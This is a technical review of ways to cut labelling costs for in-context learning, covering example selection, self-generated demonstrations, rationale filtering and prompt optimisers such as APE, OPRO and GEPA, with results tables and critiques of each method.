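AdaICL, a method for choosing which examples to annotate, was tested on seven open models with 1.3 to 65 billion parameters, usually with a budget of 20 labels and five retrieved examples per prompt. The main reported gain is 4.4 points over earlier methods. On classification, AdaICL beat the best alternative for each task by 1.9 points with GPT-J and 3.2 with the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. On topic and sentiment tasks, GPT-Neo with examples chosen by AdaICL beat its best score with randomly chosen ones, using a third as many labels.

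The choice of embedding model can affect accuracy more than the method for selecting examples. When the examples to label were chosen at random, accuracy on TREC was 54.7% with one embedding model and 34.8% with another. On Amazon reviews, the best model for TREC was the worst of three, about 10 points behind the leader. In the same experiment, AdaICL beat random choice by an average of 5.2 points. Changing the embedding model requires no labels in the pool, but finding one that suits the task requires a development set.

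LM-DPP, the method of Wang and colleagues, prefers examples whose text the model finds familiar. It measures familiarity by perplexity, which is low when the model gives each successive word a high probability. If $r_i$ is the reciprocal of an example's perplexity, the program looks for the set $S$ that maximises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in S} r_i + (1 - \lambda) \log\det K_S$$

where $K_S$ is the table of similarities between the chosen examples and $\det$ is its determinant. The determinant rewards variety. For two examples with similarity $s$ it equals $1 - s^2$, which is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.1 and only 0.19 when $s$ is 0.9. Finding the best possible set would take too long, so the program adds one example at a time, each time the one that raises the total most.

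AdaICL measures confidence in the answer, while LM-DPP measures how ordinary the input is, so the two methods are less opposed than they look. For example, a plainly worded message can be hard to classify. But when Wang and colleagues tried choosing high-perplexity text in a pilot experiment, performance dropped substantially.

These are average accuracies on their nine tasks, in per cent.

| Method | GPT-J, 16 labels | GPT-J, 100 labels | Llama-2-7B, 16 labels | Llama-2-7B, 100 labels |
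|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.3 | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| Vote-k | 61.4 | 63.1 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Fast vote-k | 62.5 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 68.6 |
| LM-DPP | 63.7 | 65.8 | 67.3 | 69.7 |

Sixteen examples chosen by LM-DPP did as well as 100 random ones on both models. Sixteen random examples scored less than 3 points lower, so choosing them with LM-DPP made little difference here. When a method needs only a third or a tenth of the labels, the importance of that reduction always depends on how much extra labels improve performance.

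The gain also depends on $\lambda$. The main results use 0.6. On the five tasks for which Wang and colleagues report other values, GPT-J scores 2.2 points lower on average with 0.4. That drop is about twice LM-DPP's lead over the next best method, and a team without a development set couldn't tell which value works better.

No method was consistently best at larger annotation budgets. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-J on four tasks with 16, 100, 300 and 800 labels, and LM-DPP was best on two of the tasks at 800. On GPT-3.5-Turbo with 100 labels, it beat random choice by 5.6 points on TREC and 1.8 on MNLI, but by less than a point on SST-5 and COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect. LM-DPP was fast, however. It took about six minutes to choose 300 examples, compared with 67 minutes for vote-k, and only 24 seconds when it used the much smaller GPT-2 for scoring.

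### When random choice is good enough

Labelling every word in a sentence is slow and often needs a linguist, so choosing the right sentences to label should be especially valuable. In *In-Context Learning on a Budget*, Berger, Baumel and Stanovsky (2024) compared four selection methods on three such tasks: finding names, tagging parts of speech and marking which words depend on which. The methods were vote-k, random choice, clustering the sentences and taking one from each cluster, and taking the sentences closest to the average. GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro each got five retrieved examples per query.

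No method was consistently best, and random choice was about as good as the rest. With GPT-4 and a pool of 5% of the training examples, random choice and vote-k both reached 78% of the best fine-tuned system's score on names and 96% on parts of speech. Vote-k was slightly ahead on word dependencies, at 44% against 41%. The size of the pool mattered more than which examples it contained. With 220 labelled sentences for names, or 138 for the other two tasks, every method reached over 88% of the same model's score with the full training set as its pool.

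One likely reason is that every word in a labelled sentence has a label, so even a random pool soon includes most kinds of label. Another is that the usual embedding summarises a whole sentence, while these tasks depend on details within it. For example, two sentences about the same news event can have names in different places.

Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) addressed the second problem in *Verb-ICL*. Their program embeds each word piece in its context and finds the closest match among the chosen examples for each one in the unlabelled collection. It then adds the example that most improves these matches in total. They tested this on three tasks that involve extracting information from text and three that involve translating requests into a formal language. The table shows average scores with GPT-4o-mini, all using the same method to retrieve demonstrations. CoverICL is a 2024 successor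 to AdaICL.

| Choice of examples | 16 labels | 64 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.7 | 50.7 |
| Clustering | 42.1 | 51.7 |
| Vote-k | 39.8 | 50.6 |
| CoverICL | 42.3 | 49.4 |
| Word-piece coverage | 45.0 | 53.6 |

Vote-k was again no better than random choice with 64 labels, and CoverICL was worse. On Qwen2.5-7B, vote-k trailed random choice by more than 4 points at both budgets, though it used its original retrieval method there. Word-piece coverage scored highest on both models, so despite the earlier null result, selection can help with detailed labelling if the measure of similarity matches what the task depends on.

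Random choice is therefore a reasonable default when the model already does the task well, when each example carries many labels, or when extra labels add little. Selection helps most when the budget is very small and the task has unfamiliar conventions. Even then, with 16 labels, clustering achieved about half the gain of word-piece coverage without running the language model.

### Savings on a 2026 model

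Most of this evidence comes from models released before 2025. Bai and colleagues repeated part of their comparison on GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, with two datasets. In NCBI, the model finds disease names in medical abstracts, and in ATIS, it turns questions about flights into logical formulas. IDDS, an older method, selects examples that are close to the unlabelled collection and far from those already chosen.

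| Choice of examples | NCBI, 16 labels | NCBI, 64 labels | ATIS, 16 labels | ATIS, 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.6 | 73.5 | 33.2 | 50.8 |
| Clustering | 70.7 | 74.5 | 36.3 | 52.0 |
| IDDS | 72.8 | 72.9 | 41.2 | 53.1 |
| Word-piece coverage | 73.2 | 75.7 | 45.9 | 58.7 |

On NCBI, 16 chosen examples were as good as 64 random ones. On ATIS, 16 chosen examples scored nearly 13 points higher than 16 random ones, but 64 random examples still did better. So a newer model can benefit from selection, at least when it has to learn the output's rules from the examples. The comparison doesn't include vote-k, AdaICL or LM-DPP, so it can't show whether they also reduce the annotation a newer model needs. It also leaves out ordinary classification, where most of the older methods' gains were reported and where a recent model may need few examples or none.

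The fourfold saving is also in the number of examples, and the saving in effort may be smaller. In the GPT-4o-mini experiments with 64 labels, the NCBI sentences chosen for coverage averaged 42 words, compared with 24 for random ones. If the 16 sentences are similarly long, annotators would read about 670 words instead of 1,520, a saving of a little over half. Length alone doesn't explain the method's success, because picking the longest sentences did worse than random choice. But comparing methods at equal reading time would be more useful to someone who pays annotators by the hour.

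### Getting more out of existing labels

Another approach keeps the existing labels and improves how the prompt uses them. *You Only Edit Once* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing the set of retrieved demonstrations. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, receives the query, the retrieved examples and some runners-up, by default 16 examples in all. It can keep the set, delete one example or replace one with a runner-up. If the query is "Which city hosted the first Olympics?" and the closest match is "Who won the first Olympics?", the editor might replace that match with another question about a city.

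The researchers trained this editor by reinforcement learning. Llama-3-8B answered each training query using the edited demonstrations, and the editor got a reward of 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The trained editor makes a single change per query, and the main model answers once.

With one demonstration per prompt, average accuracy on TREC, DBpedia and Banking77 rose from 81.2% to 88.1% across four models, the newest of which was Qwen3.5-9B. With four demonstrations, the average gain was 3.0 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not used in the training, gained up to 4.4 points on a version of TREC with 50 labels. Accuracy did not improve consistently on maths problems, and two models lost 0.8 and 1.9 points on a set of algebra questions.

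This method makes better use of labels but doesn't reduce the number needed. It retrieves from a pool that people have already labelled, and training the editor takes further labelled queries. Those extra labels may account for much of the gain. Editing a single demonstration added 12.8 to 15.8 points on TREC, which was in the editor's training data, but the change was between −0.2 and +0.5 on Banking77, which was not. When the prompt has one demonstration, choosing a candidate with the right label is nearly the same as classifying the query, and the editor had been trained to do that on TREC. Editing does save space in the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B scored 87.8% on TREC with one edited example and 89.4% with four unedited ones. To show a saving in labels, an experiment would have to find that editing makes a small pool as good as a larger one. Such a saving could exist, because plain retrieval does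 better with more labels. In Krazius and colleagues' comparison of three ways to use the same labels, its average accuracy rose as the pool grew from 100 to 300.

Bai and colleagues use the labels a second time, to write notes on examples the model gets wrong. After people label the chosen examples, the model answers each one with others from the set as demonstrations. When it gets one wrong, GPT-4.1 compares the answer with the label and writes a short rule, such as an instruction to use state abbreviations in a certain kind of formula. This note then accompanies the example whenever it is retrieved for a query. With GPT-4o-mini, notes raised the average score by 1.6 points with 16 labels and 2.4 with 64. With GPT-5.4-mini, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.5 points. When GPT-4o-mini's notes came from a critique made without the correct answers, scores were 1.7 points lower on NCBI and 5.0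 lower on ATIS than with notes based on the labels.

### Labelling only half of the pool

Researchers can also use selection to decide which examples people label and which a program labels. *VIOLA* (2026) does this for video, combining a small number of expert labels with machine-made labels for other clips.

Wang and colleagues tried a version for text with GPT-J. People label 50 examples. The program then pairs each remaining example with every possible label, tests each pair as a demonstration on the 50 labelled examples, and keeps the 50 pairs that give the highest accuracy. On five of six datasets, the combined pool of 50 human-labelled examples and 50 program-labelled ones came within about a percentage point of the accuracy of 100 human-labelled examples chosen by LM-DPP. On TREC, the combined pool reached 76.5%, compared with 82.0% for the LM-DPP examples. That is about the same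 accuracy as 100 randomly chosen human-labelled examples.

The machine-made labels were mostly wrong. Only 11.5% of those for TREC were correct, fewer than random guessing among its six labels would get right. They may have contributed nothing, and any gain may have come entirely from the 50 human labels. A score for those 50 alone would show whether it did.

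## Examples written by the model itself

If a program can label part of a pool, a model might be able to write whole demonstrations, including the questions and the reasoning. Methods differ in what people still supply and in whether anything checks the model's output.

| People supply | The model writes | Check on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled questions | Rationales and answers | None |
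| Only the query | Questions, rationales and answers | None |
| A stream of past queries | Answers | None |
| Questions with final answers | Rationales | Comparison with the known answer |
| Tasks with a checking program | Whole solutions | The program |

### Answering a few unlabelled questions

In 2022, people usually wrote worked solutions for a prompt by hand. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, had the model write them instead. Their method, Auto-CoT, starts from a collection of unlabelled questions:

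1. A program sorts the questions into groups with similar meanings, for example eight groups.
2. It picks a typical question from each group, preferring short questions with short rationales.
3. The model answers these questions zero-shot, after the instruction "Let's think step by step".
4. The questions, with the model's reasoning and answers, become the demonstrations.

On ten sets of reasoning problems, GPT-3 did as well with these demonstrations as with hand-written ones, or better.

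Zhang and colleagues first tried a simpler design, which used the model's own answers to the questions most similar to each query as demonstrations. On MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic problems, this scored 82.8%, compared with 86.2% for randomly chosen questions and 91.7% for hand-written demonstrations. On two other datasets, where people had written the rationales, similar questions did better than random ones. The likely problem was therefore the model's own mistakes, since it tends to make the same ones on similar questions.

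One of their cases shows how such a mistake spreads. A chef has to cook some potatoes and has already cooked a few, and the question is how many minutes the rest will take. The first two rows below are demonstrations that the model answered zero-shot, and the third is the query.

| Potatoes | Already cooked | Minutes each | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
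| 13 | 5 | 6 | 48 | 78 |
| 15 | 8 | 9 | 63 | 135 |

In both demonstrations, the model counted the potatoes that were already cooked (and in the first it also got the sum wrong), and it then counted them again when answering the query. With random demonstrations it correctly answered 63. One of those demonstrations was also wrong, but it was about a restaurant bill, so the model didn't repeat its mistake on the potato question.

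On MultiArith, the model got 128 questions wrong with zero-shot prompting. It still missed 46.9% of these when given self-generated demonstrations chosen for similarity, but only 25.8% when the demonstrations were chosen at random. The errors were also concentrated, with the model answering 52.3% of the questions wrongly in one of eight groups.

Taking one question from each group limits the number of wrong demonstrations. If all the errors were in that one group, at least seven of the eight demonstrations would be right. The chance of all eight being right would be about 48%, not over 87.5% as Zhang and colleagues state, but they found that one or two wrong demonstrations out of eight did no overall harm. *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (2024) points out, however, that varied demonstrations may be irrelevant to the query or show an unusual method.

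In 2022, Auto-CoT saved the work of writing examples by hand. For recent models that solve maths problems equally well without worked solutions, the instruction to reason step by step is enough.

### Inventing examples or reusing old queries

*Self-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) needs only a single query, not a collection of questions. It prompts the model to invent three questions like the query, answer each one zero-shot, and then answer the query with these three as demonstrations. The prompt asks for "new", "diverse" and "creative" questions because models tend to copy the answer of an example that closely resembles the query.

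They tested this on 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that was difficult for earlier models. The average accuracy of text-davinci-003 rose from 50.8% to 53.9% when it answered directly and from 53.2% to 55.5% when it reasoned first. With GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the average gain was only 1.2 points, and accuracy on questions about causes fell from 42.3% to 12.3%. Those questions have yes-or-no answers, so a score that far below guessing suggests that many responses weren't valid answers.

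Su, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration Augmentation for Zero-shot In-context Learning*, found that the model often invented poor questions. In one case, it turned a question about the dimensions of a vector product into three near-copies, some with repeated answer options, and then changed its correct answer to a wrong one.

Their method stores up to 2,000 real user queries, with the model's answers, in a memory bank. For each new query, a program retrieves entries that are similar to the query but varied among themselves, prioritizing those the model was confident about, and puts them in the prompt. It then adds the new query and answer to the bank. When the bank is full, the program deletes half of the entries.

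The table gives average accuracy in per cent on BIG-Bench Hard and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Test | Model | Zero-shot | Invented examples | Memory bank | Human-labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-2-7B | 45.4 | 44.6 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| MMLU | Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 58.6 | 62.8 | 61.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 48.7 | 49.6 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
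| BIG-Bench Hard | GPT-4 (late 2023) | 64.1 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 72.5 |

The memory bank did about as well as human-labelled examples, but this doesn't mean that the model's answers were as good as human labels, because the human-labelled examples were the same three or four for every query in a task, while the program chose examples from the bank to suit each query. A test set also supplies many questions of the same kind, which a real service may not receive. On MMLU, inventing examples took 47 to 135 times as long as using the bank. But the bank stores users' questions, which may be private.

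A memory bank can also turn one mistake into many. Suppose the potato questions arrive one after another. The model answers the first with 21, and the program stores that answer as an example. The second query retrieves this example, and the model copies its mistake and answers 78. The third query then retrieves two examples with the same mistake. Preferring confident answers removes some mistakes, but not those the model makes confidently. The average gains suggest that such chains were uncommon or mild on these tests, but the average could rise even if the model always got one type of question wrong.

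### What a model can't teach itself

The demonstrations in these methods come entirely from the model and unlabelled text, so they don't provide information about which answers are right. They can show a format, bring out a skill the model already has, or let it do more computation before answering. But the model can't learn from them that a particular bank files disputed fees under "charges" and not "complaints".

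Chen and colleagues' results for individual tasks mostly fit this argument. The table shows the accuracy of text-davinci-003 in per cent, and in the first two columns the model answered directly. The real examples apparently had no rationales either, since accuracy was low with them on tasks where reasoning helped a lot.

| Task | Zero-shot | Three invented examples | Three real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
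| Funny changes to names | 54.4 | 66.4 | 84.0 |
| Types of translation error | 51.2 | 57.2 | 65.2 |
| Following directions | 49.2 | 68.0 | 52.8 |
| Working out a free time slot | 57.6 | 35.6 | 39.2 |
| Average of 23 tasks | 50.8 | 53.9 | 55.5 |

The first task is to pick which altered name of an artist or film is humorous, and the answer depends on the test makers' taste. Invented examples raised the score by 12 points, compared with 30 for real ones. The translation task has its own list of error types, and invented examples also produced less than half the gain of real ones there.

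By contrast, invented examples worked much better than real ones on the directions task, which has clear rules that the model probably already knew. The drop on the time slots task can't be explained by the examples being invented, because real examples lowered performance nearly as much.

### Writing an example or reading one

Self-generated demonstrations can help a model even if they contain nothing new to it. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not the Example, but the Process* that the benefit comes from writing the example. They compared three prompts on the maths sets GSM8K and MATH. The zero-shot prompt had only the test problem. The integrated prompt told the model to create and answer a similar problem and then answer the test problem, all in one response, much as Yasunaga and colleagues had done in 2023. The decoupled prompt included, as a finished example, a problem that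 the model had created earlier. These are the accuracies in per cent.

| Model | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, integrated | GSM8K, decoupled | MATH, zero-shot | MATH, integrated | MATH, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8 | 57.9 | 49.1 | 33.3 | 39.4 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 54.6 | 50.5 | 33.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.0 | 41.2 | 36.5 | 34.4 | 38.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.7 | 35.2 | 33.6 | 25.3 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
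| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1 | 16.5 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 9.9 |

The integrated prompt was best in every case. The scores are low because the models had to answer without writing out a solution, and the created problems also had only final answers.

Several further tests help to explain the difference:

- **Same examples:** When GPT-4o received the very examples it had written under the integrated prompt as finished ones, it scored 52.2% on GSM8K and 33.7% on MATH, still below the integrated scores. Better examples therefore don't explain the whole difference.
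- **Copying:** When GPT-4o had to copy out the finished example before answering, its MATH score rose from 32.6% to 35.9%. Inventing the problem added only another 1.9 points. For Gemini, it added 0.6.
- **Random letters:** Having Llama-3.3-70B write 50 random letters first gave 33.8% on GSM8K, about the same as a finished example.
- **Reasoning allowed:** With chain of thought on MATH, the integrated prompt beat zero-shot by only 1.2 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.8 for Gemini. The finished example lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 2.5 points.

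These results suggest that writing something relevant before the answer partly makes up for the missing chain of thought. This would explain why the gain is so small when the model can reason freely.

Finished examples can help, but how much evidently depends partly on what they contain. Gwak and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B add a note on why it had created each problem. With this note, the finished example raised accuracy on GSM8K from 33.6% to 41.6%, compared with 35.2% for the integrated prompt without notes. A team should expect little from saving model-written questions with bare answers, but examples that explain their method may be worth keeping.

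### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

People can supply the missing information as final answers, which take much less time to write than rationales. In reinforced in-context learning (2024), the model samples several rationales for each question, and a program keeps those that end in the right answer.

This method produces no example for a question the model never gets right. In *From Observation to Intervention* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B produced usable rationales for 86% of the training questions in GSM8K but only 63% of those in DROP, a reading test. The questions without rationales are presumably the harder ones, where examples might have been most useful.

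In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) gave the model each question with its right answer and asked for an explanation, so one attempt per question was enough. People wrote only three rationales per task, to show the format. However, an explanation written to fit a known answer may not describe a method that would have found it.

Even when the model hasn't seen the answer, it can reach the right one by a wrong method. Suppose a chef has to cook 10 potatoes, has cooked 5, and needs 3 minutes for each, and the question is how long the rest will take. A model that multiplies the number of cooked potatoes by 3 gets 15 minutes, which is correct only because 5 potatoes also remain. A filter that checks only the answer would keep this rationale.

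In October 2026, Ye and colleagues proposed testing whether a rationale also works on similar questions:

1. The model turns its rationale into a short program, here *cooked × minutes*.
2. A search finds training questions with the same logical structure, usually three.
3. The model puts each question's numbers into the program without changing the steps, and a computer runs it.
4. The example stays in the pool if a large enough share of the results are right.

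In the problem about a chef who has cooked 7 of 9 potatoes and needs 3 minutes for each one left, the faulty program gives 21 minutes. A correct program, *(total − cooked) × minutes*, gives 6 and passes. When a question needs general knowledge, a model answers the steps that ordinary code can't express.

Ye and colleagues' final examples contain both the rationale and the program. The table therefore includes a version that uses the same format but checks only the answer. GSM-Symbolic-P2 is a harder variant of GSM8K with extra clauses in each problem. Scores are percentages.

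| Test | Model | Hand-written | Answer check | Answer check, with program | Transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 79.0 | 81.9 | 73.4 | 82.1 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 87.0 | 91.6 | 84.9 | 91.7 |
| GSM-Symbolic-P2 | Llama-3-8B | 32.0 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 37.7 |
| GSM-Symbolic-P2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 65.3 |
| DROP | Llama-3-8B | 76.5 | 75.0 | 78.0 | 80.9 |
| DROP | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2 | 72.7 | 79.2 | 80.5 |

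The main reported gain is over 7 points compared with the plain answer check. The transfer test gained 0.2 to 3.2 points over whichever answer-only version did better, and it used far fewer examples. For Llama-3-8B, it kept 52% of the GSM8K questions instead of 86%. Randomly cutting the answer-checked pool to the same size lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2.7 points, so the transfer test's better examples made up for having fewer of them.

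But when each rationale had to work on five similar questions instead of three, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 91.7% to 87.8% on GSM8K and from 65.3% to 56.3% on the harder variant. Both scores are lower than with the plain answer check. Ye and colleagues think the extra questions were less similar, so sound rationales failed the test and the pool had too little variety. A team would need a development set to find the right number of questions.

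The method also raised the scores of a newer reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On GSM8K, the model scored 87.9% zero-shot, 84.4% with hand-written demonstrations, 90.0% with the answer check and 94.5% with the transfer test. The hand-written prompt had only a few worked solutions, while the pool began as 7,473 training questions with known answers, so these results don't show that self-generated demonstrations need less annotation. A comparison at equal annotation time would have to give the model only a small set of answers, and similar questions for the transfer test would then be hard to find.

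### Many labels in a short prompt

Large numbers of labelled answers can also go into training a model to write demonstrations. Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues (2025), in *GRAD*, used reinforcement learning to train models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to write examples for each query in at most 300 tokens. A frozen model then answers the query with those examples in its prompt. The writer's reward is

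$$R = \frac{1}{1 + L} + A + \frac{n}{2}$$

where $A$ is 1 for a complete, correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of examples. $L$ is lower when the answering model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The last term drops to zero if there are more than four examples. Four examples earn 2 points, as much as the other two terms can earn together, so a wrong answer with four examples can score higher than a right answer with one.

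When Qwen2.5-14B both wrote the examples and answered the questions, accuracy on GSM8K was 72.8% zero-shot, 84.1% with examples from the untrained model and 90.9% with GRAD. The corresponding scores on a selection of science and logic questions from MMLU were 48.3%, 59.8% and 65.3%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each gained less than one percentage point over zero-shot on GSM8K.

The 14B model's zero-shot score is suspiciously low, given that the 7B model scored 83.9%. Answers could not exceed 256 tokens, which may have cut off many of the larger model's solutions. If so, short examples would have helped by getting it to write shorter answers. GRAD saves space in the prompt but still needs labels, since its training used about 4,700 questions with known answers. Nothing checked whether the examples themselves were correct.

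Honda and colleagues shorten the prompt by replacing the examples with notes. They give GPT-4.1 100 to 150 labelled examples, each with a model-written rationale, and ask it to write a "cheat sheet" on the difficult points. At test time, the prompt contains the cheat sheet and two examples that show the format. On eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the cheat sheet prompts averaged 90.0% accuracy with about 2,000 tokens of input. Showing every example gave 91.0% with about 42,000 tokens, and showing eight gave 87.1%.

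These eight tasks were chosen because GPT-4.1 did better on them with many examples than with eight. On GSM8K, GPQA and a set of 500 MATH problems, the model gained nothing from more examples, and the cheat sheet did no better than eight examples.

People can read a cheat sheet and correct it, which is a practical advantage. On a task about unclear pronouns, the sheet included advice to use common sense where the right answer was "ambiguous". Removing that advice and adding a warning raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%. If the researchers found the fault by studying test errors, the new score is somewhat optimistic. Even so, the correction took far less work than labelling more examples. Automatic instruction optimisers search for similar improvements by trial and error.

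### Solutions for agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions and reading the results. A demonstration for an agent is a trajectory, a full record of its thoughts, actions and results. Trajectories are long, so writing many by hand is impractical.

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, had GPT-4o produce its own examples for AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for tasks such as making payments or sending email. The agent attempted each training task, and a program checked the result. Successful trajectories were pooled as demonstrations for the tasks still unsolved. After several rounds, the agent had solved 141 of 147 tasks.

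The table shows how GPT-4o did on 168 new tasks. The last column gives the share of tasks on which repeated runs succeeded.

| Demonstrations | Tasks completed (%) | Completed repeatedly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 22.0 |
| One hand-written | 50.6 | 40.5 |
| One self-generated, random | 58.9 | 43.5 |
| One self-generated, most similar | 64.0 | 57.1 |
| Two self-generated, chosen as a set | 65.8 | 61.3 |

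The hand-written trajectory was simplified and the same for every task, so hand-written trajectories matched to each task might have done as well. With only 168 tasks, the difference between one similar trajectory and two could also be due to chance, but the gain over no demonstrations is much too large to be.

This is consistent with the idea that a model can't get new information from its own output alone. GPT-4o could evidently complete most of the training tasks with enough attempts and examples, and the checking program selected the successful attempts. The trajectories also record the apps' responses, which may have contained information the model lacked.

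These demonstrations are expensive because the agent rereads them at every step. Each additional trajectory adds about 100,000 tokens per task, and using two instead of one raised the average cost by 40%. A cheaper option is to add up to two short excerpts at each step, taken from points where the agent had a similar thought. The excerpts generally helped and added almost no cost, but they helped less than whole trajectories and did not improve the best result in the table. On harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, completion was 38.7% with two self-generated trajectories, compared with 33.6% with the hand-written one.

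People still have to write the tests that check the agent's work. AppWorld's tests check that the agent made every required change and no others, and for some tasks they also compare its final answer with a known one. A team with its own apps would have to write such tests for each training task, which could take longer than labelling an ordinary example. But once a test exists, the agent can attempt the task any number of times without further annotation.

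## Prompt optimisers that learn from labelled data

A prompt optimiser scores many versions of a prompt on the same labelled examples and keeps the best, much as Gupta and colleagues' agent reused its tests. A three-round search brought no gain in Krazius and colleagues' comparison, but optimisers that search for longer and learn from individual mistakes have brought large gains on some tasks.

### From APE to MIPROv2

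An early method was Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. APE shows a model a few solved examples, five in the main experiments, and asks what instruction would lead to those answers. It then scores each suggested instruction on a small random batch of labelled examples, and tests only the promising ones on more to save computation. The highest-scoring instruction becomes the prompt.

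On 24 simple language tasks, the instructions that APE found for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, matched or beat human-written ones. The average score over the middle half of the results was 0.810 for APE's instructions and 0.749 for the human-written ones. Having the model write variations on the best instructions added little. On three tasks, putting demonstrations after the chosen instruction lowered accuracy, perhaps because APE had selected that instruction for use without demonstrations.

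*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPRO, which also keeps a record of earlier attempts. At each step, OPRO gives a model past instructions with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and a few examples of the task. The model then writes up to eight new instructions. On GSM8K, PaLM 2-L scored 34.0% with no instruction, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", and 80.2% with OPRO's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". The 80.2% figure is slightly inflated because the published instructions are the ones with the highest test scores.

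Finding that instruction took many labelled problems, although nothing in it comes from them. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a replication that followed the original set-up, sampled 3.5% of GSM8K's training problems, or about 260, in each of 100 rounds. If each round drew a fresh sample, the search would have used about 97% of the 7,473 labelled problems.

MIPROv2, from 2024, searches over instructions and demonstrations together. In the configuration that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) used in *GEPA*, a model proposes 18 instructions, and the program builds 18 sets of demonstrations by running the system on labelled examples and keeping successful runs. For a single prompt, that makes 324 combinations. MIPROv2 tries some of them, fits a statistical model to predict which others will score well, and uses its remaining trials on those.

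### How GEPA revises a prompt

GEPA, the method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, has a model read the failed cases, because a score alone does not show what went wrong. The method needs labelled feedback examples, which the model can learn from, and a labelled development set, which is used only for scoring.

1. The program scores the starting prompt on the whole development set and puts it in a pool.
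2. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on three feedback examples, recording the reasoning, any search results and the answers.
3. A model reads these records along with the scores and written comments on what was wrong, and revises the prompt.
4. The program runs the revised prompt on the same three examples and discards it if the score hasn't improved.
5. If the score has improved, the program tests the new prompt on the whole development set and adds it to the pool.
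6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it reaches a limit on rollouts, then returns the prompt with the best average on the development set.

If a system has several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn.

The choice in step 2 matters because always revising the best prompt so far can leave the search stuck. GEPA instead keeps any prompt that has the top score on at least one development example, unless another prompt is at least as good on every example and better on some. Suppose the pool contains three prompts and the development set has four examples.

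| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | 75% |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | right | 50% |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |

GEPA drops C because A solves every example that C solves, and example 3 as well. It keeps B because only B solves example 4. A is among the best on three examples and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B may contain advice that A lacks, and a revision of B can build on it. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule led to an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the top scorer.

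### Labels and rollouts

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, and HoVer requires a system to find the documents needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model obeys precise constraints on its answer. In PUPA, a system has to get help from an outside model without revealing the user's private details. The other two are sets of maths problems. These are the results for GPT-4.1 Mini, in per cent.

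| Task | Feedback examples | Development examples | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 150 | 300 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 150 | 300 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 150 | 300 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 111 | 111 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 45 | 45 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | about 123 | about 123 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | | | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

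The annotation budget therefore ranged from 90 to 450 examples, not counting the test questions. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA used 1,839 rollouts on AIME, or about 20 per labelled problem, and 7,051 on HoVer. Agrawal and colleagues emphasise that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than reinforcement learning. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA also had a higher average score, 54.9% compared with 48.9%. Using fewer rollouts saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of examples that people have to label.

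Some labels also contain more than an answer. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the comments in step 3 list the relevant documents that the system failed to find, so someone must have marked those documents for every question. The gain on AIME is less certain than the others because the test has only 30 problems, each attempted five times, so ten points amount to three problems.

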